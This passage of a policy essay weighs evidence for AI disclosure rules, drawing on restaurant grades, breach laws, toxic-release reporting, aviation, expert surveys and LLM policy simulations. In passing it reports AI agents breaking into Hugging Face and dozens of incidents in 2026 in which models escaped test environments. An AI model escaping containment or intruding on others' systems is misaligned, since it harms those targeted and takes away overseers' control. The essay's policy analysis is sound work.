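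A reporting duty similarly relies on developers believing that officials will check their answers, which gives them a reason to write carefully. Two countries could pass the same law and get different reports because developers in one have learned that officials don't follow up. The union's reaction also suggests that a small pilot can avoid opposition that a national rule would provoke.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

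The best-known success of a disclosure rule is Los Angeles County's requirement that restaurants display a grade card from their latest hygiene inspection. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county voted for the rule within a month, and it took effect in January 1998.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that hygiene grade cards for restaurants in Los Angeles raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 percent more than it would have with a B. Inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other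 digestive disorders, and concluded that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

The finding travelled widely. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified. Most of these jurisdictions used it to justify compulsory grades, although Jin and Leslie had found little difference between cities that required restaurants to post the card and cities that left it to them. (Restaurants in the second group may have expected a requirement soon.)

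Ho and colleagues initially believed that restaurant grades had reduced hospital admissions in Los Angeles. They planned to use admissions as a main outcome in a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, but calculated that random variation would make even a 20 percent reduction hard to detect. To find out why the Los Angeles study had detected an effect, they extended its hospital data from five years to 26. One of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had struck the south of the state in the years before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, and admissions there had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found a nearly identical benefit, although none of those counties had introduced grades.

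The table gives the change in admissions from 1995–1997 to 1998–1999 on a logarithmic scale, where −0.19 means a fall of about 17 percent.

| Hospital admissions | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives an effect of about zero (0.02 before rounding). For the same counties and years, the original formula gives −0.28, which would be a fall of about a quarter. That formula applies a single trend to both kinds of illness in the comparison counties, although one was falling and the other rising.

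In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their result when the comparison is with central and northern California, but accept that it is insignificant when the comparison is with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This could explain a fall in those counties after January 1998, but not one that began years earlier. Showing this spillover would also require evidence other than the fall it is meant to explain.

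Ho and colleagues overturned the evidence that disclosure reduced harm, but they did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so there is still evidence that disclosure changed conduct. Harm was harder to measure than conduct, even with thousands of restaurants and hospital records for a whole state. An AI regulator will have only a handful of firms to study and no equivalent of the hospital records.

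### Notices about stolen data

Data breach laws are closer to AI incident reporting than restaurant grades are, because they make a firm disclose its own failure. A firm that loses people's personal data must tell them, so that they can protect themselves against identity theft. The prospect of having to notify people also gives firms a reason to spend more on security.

American states passed data breach notification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti made this comparison in a 2008 draft, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using reports consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2007. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* gives the draft's result as an average reduction in identity theft of 2 percent. The effect was not statistically significant,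 according to the draft's conclusion as quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* The final paper, published in 2011, used data up to 2009. Its estimate was 6.1 percent, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

The laws can only prevent thefts that start with a breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite figures that put these at up to 35 percent of known cases. If the whole 6.1 percent reduction came from that group, the laws prevented at least 17 percent of the thefts that breaches would have caused (6.1 / 35). The true effect could be larger, because a letter about a breach may prompt victims to report a theft they would otherwise not have reported.

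The estimate tripled after two more years of data, which is a reason not to judge AI laws early. The estimate is also an average over very different laws. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* lists differences in whether firms must also inform regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a firm has to send a notice. A more recent paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

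A similar comparison would fail for the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. These states are also introducing their laws in different years, but the same few developers serve all three. A developer that improves its security to satisfy California also protects people in Illinois, so Illinois would no longer be a useful comparison.

### Toxic releases and who measures them

Since 1987, American factories that handle certain toxic chemicals have had to report each year how much they release into air, water and soil. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) reported that the requirement covered 581 chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, where residents, journalists and investors can look up a single plant.

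Reported chemical releases fell 42 percent between 1998 and 2003, according to EPA figures in Trellis' *2003 Toxics Release Inventory Shows Continued Decline in Chemical Releases*. EPA's *Measuring the Impact of Source Reduction* describes a fairly steady decline from 1991 to 2021. Factories also reported 470,000 projects to produce less toxic waste during those 30 years.

Factories measure or estimate the releases they report to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported emissions with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always coincide with similar drops in the readings. The inventory can also overstate pollution. ProPublica sent a reporter to Portland to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air, which turned out not to exist.

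Even if releases really fell, disclosure may not have caused the reduction. Factories also had to meet ordinary pollution limits, and equipment that removes one pollutant may remove others. The economist Linda Bui studied oil refineries, using differences in state rules on toxic chemicals and in the regulation of other pollutants. She concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not the only cause.

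The inventory is therefore good evidence that thousands of firms will file reports for decades, but weaker evidence that filing makes them pollute less. AI developers face the same mixture of pressures. If they report better security next year, the cause could be a reporting law, demands from customers or fear of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

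In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report errors and near misses. They had little reason to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

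Confidentiality makes reporting safe, and the FAA also gives pilots a reason to report. If it discovers a violation by other means, it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no others in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots who stay silent risk a penalty, since a controller may have seen the mistake. Unlike most software engineers, pilots also have their own physical safety at stake.

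These incentives explain why people report, but the number of reports does not measure how often mistakes happen, because a rise could mean more danger or more candour. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and there is no second airline industry without confidential reporting to serve as a comparison. Kolt and colleagues can fairly cite aviation as proof that a reporting culture is possible, but the reports cannot be used to work out how many crashes it has prevented.

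### Four conditions applied to AI

Across these industries, reporting seems more likely to help when reports use comparable measures, reach an audience able to act, are open to outside checks, and do not ruin the people who make them. No study has tested these four conditions together, so they are only a list of things to look for. The table compares AI rules now in force or recently tried with these conditions.

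| Condition | Compute reporting | AI incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable measure | Partly: operations are a common unit, but equal totals can hide unequal capability | No: companies and states count different events |
| Audience able to act | Officials only, and only if they have engineers and legal powers | Partly: other developers could act on a quick warning, but California will publish only yearly anonymised totals |
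| Verification | Possible with cloud companies' records, but not yet routine | Mostly by accident, when a victim or a prosecutor finds out |
| Protection for reporters | Secrecy | Secrecy in California, without aviation's waiver of penalties |

A common measure can become less informative after a disclosure rule takes effect. The Transparency Policy Project describes research by Ho on restaurant hygiene grades, which found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York, so diners could learn little from an A. Compute is less vulnerable to this problem than a grade because measuring it doesn't require judgment, but incident counts are more vulnerable. If one company counts every blocked attempt by an agent to leave its test environment and another counts only successful escapes, the first will look more dangerous even though it is more careful.

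The choice of analogy depends mostly on who sees the disclosure. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a poor hygiene score. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp showed hygiene scores for San Francisco, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others, and a prominent warning on the worst ones brought a further 9 percent fall. The same scores had more effect when customers saw them while choosing a restaurant. Compute reports go to officials in confidence, so customers can't react to them, and the restaurant evidence has almost no bearing on them. It is more relevant to the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish, though few customers will read one before using a chatbot.

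Other developers are a more promising audience for incident reports, as the near miss outside Washington shows. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers should receive information about others' risks and near misses only if they report their own. This gives firms a reason to take part that does not depend on fines. The incentive would be weaker for a developer that thinks it is ahead and has little to learn, and competitors might hesitate to tell each other about their weaknesses.

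An agency can hardly use statistics to verify reports from so few firms. Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of reported emissions against Benford's law. Under this law, about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural sets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Made-up numbers often break this pattern. The test needs hundreds of reports, so an agency with 15 filers would have to inspect logs or ask the company that rented out the chips.

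Protecting those who report is the hardest condition to copy from aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous by removing the name from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but removing OpenAI's name from a report about agents that broke into Hugging Face would not conceal which company it was. A regulator would have to rely on waiving penalties, and a waiver for large companies could excuse carelessness that the law ought to punish. Aviation's limits on protection suggest a compromise, in which the regulator waives penalties for near misses that a developer reports promptly, but not for actual break-ins.

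California's lawsuit against OpenAI could make developers either less or more willing to disclose incidents. Some may conclude that volunteering 27 incidents only drew attention to OpenAI. Others may notice that the complaint emphasizes the incidents OpenAI did not volunteer, and decide that partial disclosure is the most dangerous course.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Some arguments for AI reporting rely on history where no measured effect is available. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from the history of the internet, consumer products such as tobacco, and energy.

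The internet's early designers connected a small community of researchers who mostly trusted each other, and strong security came later, at great expense. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this history that early choices can fix a technology's path for decades, so developers should assess risks while a design is still easy to change.

By the 1960s, cigarette companies' own researchers had evidence that smoking caused cancer, but the companies kept disputing this in public. Scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast global warming fairly accurately around 1980, but the company later stressed how uncertain such forecasts were. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the histories of consumer products and energy that governments should use an industry's expertise but check its claims independently. They favour publication requirements, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.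 The energy case also supports their view that simulations can be useful evidence before harm occurs.

These histories show that a company can know about a danger for years while its regulator and customers do not. Regulators can also learn from them where to look, such as in research that a company commissioned and never published.

Well-known cases of corporate concealment cannot show how often companies hide serious dangers, because people remember these companies for what they hid. Suppose firms played down the risks of 100 new products, and ten proved deadly. Historians would write about those ten, and a legislator who read their books would conclude that corporate reassurance usually conceals a disaster, although it did so only one time in ten.

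The histories also cannot show what a disclosure law would have achieved. The US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, but Americans still took decades to give up cigarettes, even with the help of taxes and smoking bans. Earlier disclosure by the companies would probably have saved lives, but we can't estimate how many from this parallel.

Examples of success can be just as selective as examples of failure. Bommasani and colleagues balance the failures with a section of positive examples, but this does not make either group representative. Collins describes a study by DellaVigna and Linos that measured how far selection can distort a record. It examined trials of nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. The study compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units, which are government agencies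 or contractors that test nudges. The journal trials raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70 percent of the gap.

A legislature could reduce this bias by choosing its comparison cases before it knows their outcomes, for instance by taking every federal disclosure duty from a single decade. The studies that Ho and colleagues review suggest that the results would be mixed. Report cards steered patients toward better nursing homes, but only slightly. Grades for schools briefly affected house prices. Report cards on heart surgery made patients worse off overall, because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated. If the public judges an AI developer by its number of incidents, the developer could similarly respond by looking less hard for them.

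## Expert surveys and simulations of untried rules

Legislators often consider rules that nobody has tried in a comparable setting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Governments therefore ask experts what they expect a rule to do, and researchers have started to ask language models as well.

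### What 76 experts thought in August 2024

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures and received 76 complete responses. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks if companies applied it to models above 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

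Two of the measures closely match the tools discussed here. "Pre-registration of large training runs" meant telling a state body about upcoming runs above a certain size, much as the US Commerce Department proposed a month later. "Deploying powerful models in stages" meant gradually widening access to a hosted model as monitoring increased confidence in its safety, before publishing any parameters.

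| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination | In experts' top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Staged deployment | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 41% |
| Pre-registration of training runs | 42% | 32% | 46% | 34% | 18% |

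The middle columns give the share of experts who agreed that the measure would reduce that risk. They don't show how large a reduction anyone expected.

An expert who picked ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given one 37 percent of the time. Audits ranked first, experts chose staged deployment slightly more often than random picking would predict, and pre-registration ranked 24th, chosen half as often as random picking would predict. Hardly any experts considered pre-registration technically infeasible, so most of those who left it out must have thought other measures would do more.

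Their written comments suggest why. Some wrote that registration may not reduce risk unless the government can intervene, and that a description of a training run may not show what the model will be able to do. Others pointed out that problems such as bias depend little on the size of a run. A couple thought registration might help more against laboratory accidents or threats to human survival, which were not among the four risks. Registration might therefore have ranked higher in a survey about different risks.

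### A competent regulator, by assumption

Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions made the measures easier to compare, but they left out most of what a country would need to know before adopting one. The New York City department that overlooked most of the potential problems in employers' audits, for example, did not fit the assumption of a competent regulator.

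The assumption about oversight can change how measures rank as well as how much support they get, because some measures depend on good oversight more than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that audits would prevent 30 of every 100 harmful incidents under a competent regulator but only 5 under a weak one, while staged release would prevent 15 under a competent regulator and 10 under a weak one. If p is the probability that the regulator is competent, audits prevent 30p + 5(1 − p) incidents on average and staged release prevents 15p + 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one-quarter. A legislator who thinks p is lower than that should choose staged release, even if every expert in the survey preferred audits and would be right to do so under a competent regulator.

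The assumption may also have made registration look redundant, since a competent regulator would probably already know who was training large models.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures, and several experts complained that the answers depended on large "ifs". Those ifs are the most useful part of the survey for a country that wants to predict what a rule will do at home. On staged deployment, for example, the experts warned that:

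- people who plan serious misuse can wait for the full release;
- some risks appear only when a model has many users of different kinds;
- staging helps less if the developer intends to publish the parameters anyway;
- an uneventful first stage may give false assurance.

A legislature can compare each warning with its own circumstances. For example, if developers in its jurisdiction mostly publish open-weight models, the third warning matters more to it than the 41 percent figure.

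### Disagreement behind the average

The 41 percent figure also combines groups of specialists who differed. Judging by the published breakdown, about 17 of the 29 AI safety experts put staged deployment in their top ten (59 percent), compared with 14 of the other 47 (30 percent). With 27 measures to compare, one such gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, one possible explanation is that AI safety experts know more about how staging works. Another is that they care more about the kinds of harm that staging could catch. A government worried mainly about elections or discrimination would have reason to give their support less weight.

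People who work at AI companies made up 17 percent of those invited to the survey but only 8 percent of those who answered, or about six people. People at these companies are the most likely to have carried out a staged release. Uuk and colleagues think the sample may lean towards people who are especially worried about AI.

Nobody answering the survey in August 2024, when the most capable models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, could have known about the restricted cyber models of 2026 or the break-in at Hugging Face. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is newer and larger, but it used the judgements of 272 experts to rank risks. Its panel judged that several risks would still have at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe after "pragmatic mitigations". That is a reason to look for better tools, but it doesn't show whether opinion about registration or staging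 has changed since 2024.

### How many independent opinions?

Agreement among 76 people is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately than if they learned from the same few cases, because a mistake about one of those cases would mislead many of them at once.

Statisticians have a standard way to express this. If n experts make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, their average judgement is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent experts:

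n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts were 0.1, a panel of 76 would count as about nine independent experts (76 / 8.5). Doubling the panel to 152 would raise this only to 9.4, and no panel of any size could count as more than ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI governance experts, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

Uuk and colleagues found experts for their survey through influential papers, recommendations from colleagues and professional networks. Those who agreed to be named include Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds, and Kevin Klyman, who worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A legislator who cites the survey to support Heim's argument therefore counts Heim's opinion twice.

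The measures also have a shared history. The staged deployment item drew on three sources. Anthony Barrett, who also answered the survey, co-wrote one of them. Another is by Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2. The third is a 2023 survey of expert opinion, which was also the only source for the item on pre-registration. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a later review, lists both surveys in its references. A reader who found all of these could easily mistake them for independent findings, though they draw on some of the same people and sources.

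Experts who rely on the same example could all be misled by it. Several who supported incident reporting compared it to aviation, but the number of reports pilots file does not measure how many crashes the reporting system prevented. If people in the field overestimate what that system achieved, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

The objection has limits, because people who draw on the same cases can still reach different conclusions. Registration, for example, did badly in a survey that Heim himself answered. Correlation also matters much less for the written comments than for the percentages. Once one expert has pointed out that malicious users can wait for the full release, anyone can check whether that is true of a particular plan, however many colleagues would have written the same thing.

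Defenders of expert surveys can also reply that structured judgement is better than unstated judgement. A legislature that ignores the survey will still rely on somebody's opinion, perhaps from an adviser or lobbyist who never writes down their assumptions. Uuk and colleagues asked about each risk separately, let people answer "I don't know" and collected around 120 pages of reasons. Readers can therefore see that the experts who supported audits assumed a competent regulator, and can reject the conclusion if they don't have one.

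This is a good argument for conducting surveys, but it doesn't answer the objection about independence, because a survey records any mistake the experts share without correcting it. A structured survey can even make the problem worse by turning opinions into percentages that look like measurements. A reader could take "62–87%" for the amount by which audits reduce risk, when it is the share of respondents who expect some reduction.

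### Simulating a law with language models

Another approach is to have a language model describe what would happen under a law. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried this for three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Their method has four steps:

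1. For each harm, they took three short stories, set in the United States in 2029, that GPT-4 had written in 2024.
2. Members of the public had read such stories and suggested remedies, 31 of them for political manipulation. A computer selected a combination of remedies, and OpenAI's model o3-mini rewrote each story as if legislators had enacted them.
3. The same model scored the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm and the number of people affected. The drop in the scores, with severity given 65 percent of the weight, counted as the reduction in harm.
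4. The computer kept the combinations that did best, mixed and altered them, and repeated the process.

For example, if a rewritten story lowered severity from 4 to 2.5 and the number affected from 4 to 3, harm would fall by 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.325.

"Best" depended on two other scores as well. The four authors rated what each remedy would cost the organisation that had to carry it out, from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding), or marked it as nonviable. Members of the public had rated how strongly they agreed with each remedy and how urgent they thought it was. The overall score was

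F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C the total cost and D the average public rating, all converted to a common scale. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ.

The recommendations depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, there were usually one or two recommended remedies. When only the reduction in harm counted, there were eleven on average, often including some that the authors had marked as nonviable. Comparing results under different weights helps policymakers separate disagreements about what a law would do from disagreements about how much to spend.

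Barnett and colleagues checked the scoring by asking 109 people to rate 18 of the stories. The model's scores matched the average human ratings fairly closely, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number affected. Two Claude models gave lower scores overall, but the drop between the old and new stories did not differ significantly from the drop in the first model's scores. These checks show that the model's scores are roughly those an average reader would give. Barnett and colleagues report no comparison with the effect of a real policy, and state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

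The method is weakest at the rewriting step, where the model's text determines what a law does. In one of the original stories, a newspaper has replaced a journalist called Jenna with AI. The model then rewrote the story under two remedies that limited AI in journalism and strengthened its "human element". In the new version, a headline appears "handwritten in warm ink by a seasoned reporter" and the newspaper's readers are moved by what they read. Someone reading this version may well find it less severe than the original, even though Jenna still doesn't have her old job.

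The averages give a similar reason for caution. The one or two remedies chosen under equal weights lowered severity by 1.28 points, and the eleven chosen for harm reduction alone lowered it by 1.76. One or two well-chosen remedies may achieve nearly three-quarters of what eleven can, or the model may describe less severe harm whenever a prompt mentions a new law. The simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also largely assumes compliance, as the expert survey did, because the instructions present the remedies as enacted and give the model no reason to describe companies that ignore them.

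Neither compute reporting nor staged release is among the remedies for political manipulation or unemployment. The closest remedy is for technology companies to "limit access to the use of AI models", which at least one of the four authors considered legally or technically infeasible. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to particular models in 2026. The proposal may have meant something much broader, such as limiting the public's access to all models, but when a panel rates such a short phrase, its ratings don't show which version it rejected.

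Members of the public ranked independent third-party audits 23rd of 31 options for addressing political manipulation, while the experts in the 2024 survey ranked audits first of 27. The two groups were considering different risks and alternatives, so neither ranking refutes the other. But a government planning to rely on audits to reassure the public about elections would have reason to survey voters before surveying more experts.

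## Acting on evidence that may not transfer, and collecting evidence that does

Legislators have to decide with the evidence they have: expert ratings, a few confidential filings, and results from restaurants and factories. People disagree about whether this is enough to base regulation on, and that disagreement began before most of the evidence existed.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Some people want evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes several of them and disagrees with them. Governor Newsom asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact" when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in September 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado,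 a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to acting on estimated probabilities of catastrophe because no past data exist to calibrate them.

This position is more reasonable than it looks in a list of quotations. A legislator who had insisted on a second study before copying Los Angeles's restaurant grades would have avoided relying on a fall in illness that later researchers could not confirm.

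Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can measure, so they know more about a model's openly hostile statements than about its subtler prejudices. And there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of failure, nine successes in a row would still occur 39 percent of the time (0.9^9).

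In their second argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information.

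Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Governments could make developers register their most capable models, record how much computing power they use and where, commission independent risk assessments, document how to shut a model down, and report incidents. A less familiar goal is to let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 had such a rule. They note that lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, because a court may later read the document, and that a duty to keep records would remove that choice.

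Two of these goals conflict. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA cannot punish them, but a developer that expects a court to compare its incident file with a competitor's has a reason to investigate briefly and write little. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny to make developers compete to improve their practices, which seems more likely for documents that describe precautions than for those that describe failures.

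### Where the two sides part

In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. (The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.)

The positions have since moved closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy must help to generate evidence as well as rely on it, and that policymakers should consider how to get evidence faster when experts disagree about a risk. All 17 people who wrote the earlier article, including Narayanan, signed this one, and the three new signatories had worked on the California report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

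In that report, Bommasani and colleagues explain why they count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and history as evidence. Medicine can prioritise randomised trials because its science is mature, but researchers still lack a rigorous science of evaluating AI. A broad definition risks letting in weak evidence. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, helps address this by requiring the methods behind the evidence, including simulations, to be transparent, replicable and sound. If nobody has compared a simulated law's effects with those of a real one, the simulation might be transparent and replicable but still not sound.

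Bommasani also wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to develop consensus the way the UN's climate panel does, through repeated discussion and with dissent on the record. A legislature could use that record to see which assumption divides the experts, something an average rating doesn't show.

What remains in dispute is mostly cost: the cost of a mistaken rule, the cost of delay, and how easily a legislature can undo a mistake. Let p be the probability that a danger is real and that the rule would prevent it. Let H be the harm if the legislature waits, c the yearly cost of an unnecessary rule, and T the number of years before somebody repeals it. Acting now is better when

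p × H > (1 − p) × c × T

With invented values of 400 for H and 10 for c, a rule that lasts two years if it proves unnecessary is worth adopting when p is above about 5 percent (20 / 420). If the rule would last 20 years, p must be above 33 percent (200 / 600). For someone who estimates H at 40, p must be above 33 percent even for the two-year rule (20 / 60). Two legislators can therefore agree on the probability of a danger but vote differently because one expects the law to be permanent.

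Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows p. But to use the inequality, we only need to judge whether p is above or below the threshold, so their objection matters less for a rule with a threshold of 5 percent than for one with a threshold of 33 percent.

Compute reporting takes fairly little work and is fairly easy to reverse. The American proposal would have taken each firm a few hundred hours a year, and a new president cancelled the underlying order within days of taking office. But a rule can become harder to change as more states adopt it. California, New York and Illinois now all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so correcting that number would require action by three legislatures. The California report recommends that laws include a way to replace the measure as well as update its value.

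Opponents also fear that light duties will lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if reports persuade legislators to go further, the evidence has served its purpose. This assumes the reports give a fair picture. If a law requires reports only of failures, with no record of how many uses went well, those reports will supply arguments for restriction whatever the true failure rate.

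A legal duty to stage releases is a substantive rule, and the losses it causes are harder to reverse. Customers who wait six months for a useful model don't get those months back. But a developer that publishes a model's parameters can never recall them. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to require delay before a developer publishes open weights, and a reason against requiring it for hosted models, which the developer can still withdraw.

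### A governor who changed his mind

Newsom himself changed his position once there was evidence. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, he endorsed much stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI, which opposed Californian legislation in 2024, now wants the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

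People who favour a high standard of evidence can say that the system worked, because California waited, the harm appeared, and so far it has been limited. Casper and colleagues could reply that nothing guaranteed the warning would be so mild. Both are right about 2026, but one state's luck with its first incidents is weak evidence about whether waiting would be safe with the next danger.

The November package mixes rules that need very different amounts of evidence. Cutting the deadline for incident reports to 48 hours adds little burden and is easy to undo. Limiting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, would be a large burden for little benefit if the danger is small, and useless if the limit comes too late. CalMatters also lists a proposal to make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could inform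 decisions about that limit.

A cautious legislature would collect a year of those disclosures before setting a limit. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks there isn't time for that. He cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible by summer 2027 and wants rules in force within nine months at most. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that expectations about the date vary widely. If Wiblin is right, the state would have to set the limit first and learn from the disclosures while applying it, but if his timetable is wrong, a limit based on it could hold back useful research for years. The disagreement is about H, the harm from waiting, and better information about past reporting rules will not settle it.

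### SB 53 as an experiment for other governments

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. They reason that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can build on what those bodies learn. Ziosi and colleagues think other governments will benefit even without copying the whole approach, since many will want assurance that developers tested a model before release, or a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

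Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the state as a test bed whose disclosures could provide information needed for future policy. For now, "experiment" is a loose description, because nobody has set aside a comparison group and other governments will see few of the results. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders will have only the yearly anonymised totals. An official in Brazil could learn that California received 12 reports, but not what happened or what anyone did about it.

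Ziosi and colleagues accept that more should follow SB 53. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say that early choices about scope, frameworks and triage will shape the state's approach for years. These choices also affect how much other governments can learn from California.

A rule's scope determines which companies the evidence covers. If California covers only the richest developers, its record will be of little use for predicting what would happen in a country whose developers are start-ups. The state could ask a few smaller firms to file the same forms voluntarily, which would at least show whether they can.

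Whether the frameworks can be compared depends on what details they give, and the Hiroshima reports were hard to compare. Answers to a few fixed questions, such as how many hours of outside testing a model received, would make the frameworks comparable while leaving companies free to decide how to manage risk.

Officials use triage, sorting incident reports by urgency, to choose which ones to investigate. An office that investigates only the urgent reports never learns which serious incidents it missed among the rest. Suppose that under a wider definition of an incident, it received 200 reports that looked minor. It could fully investigate a random sample of 40. If two proved serious, the best estimate would be ten among the 200, but because the sample is small, the true number could be between two and about 30. Another country could use that error rate, but not a count of reports alone,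 when designing its own triage.

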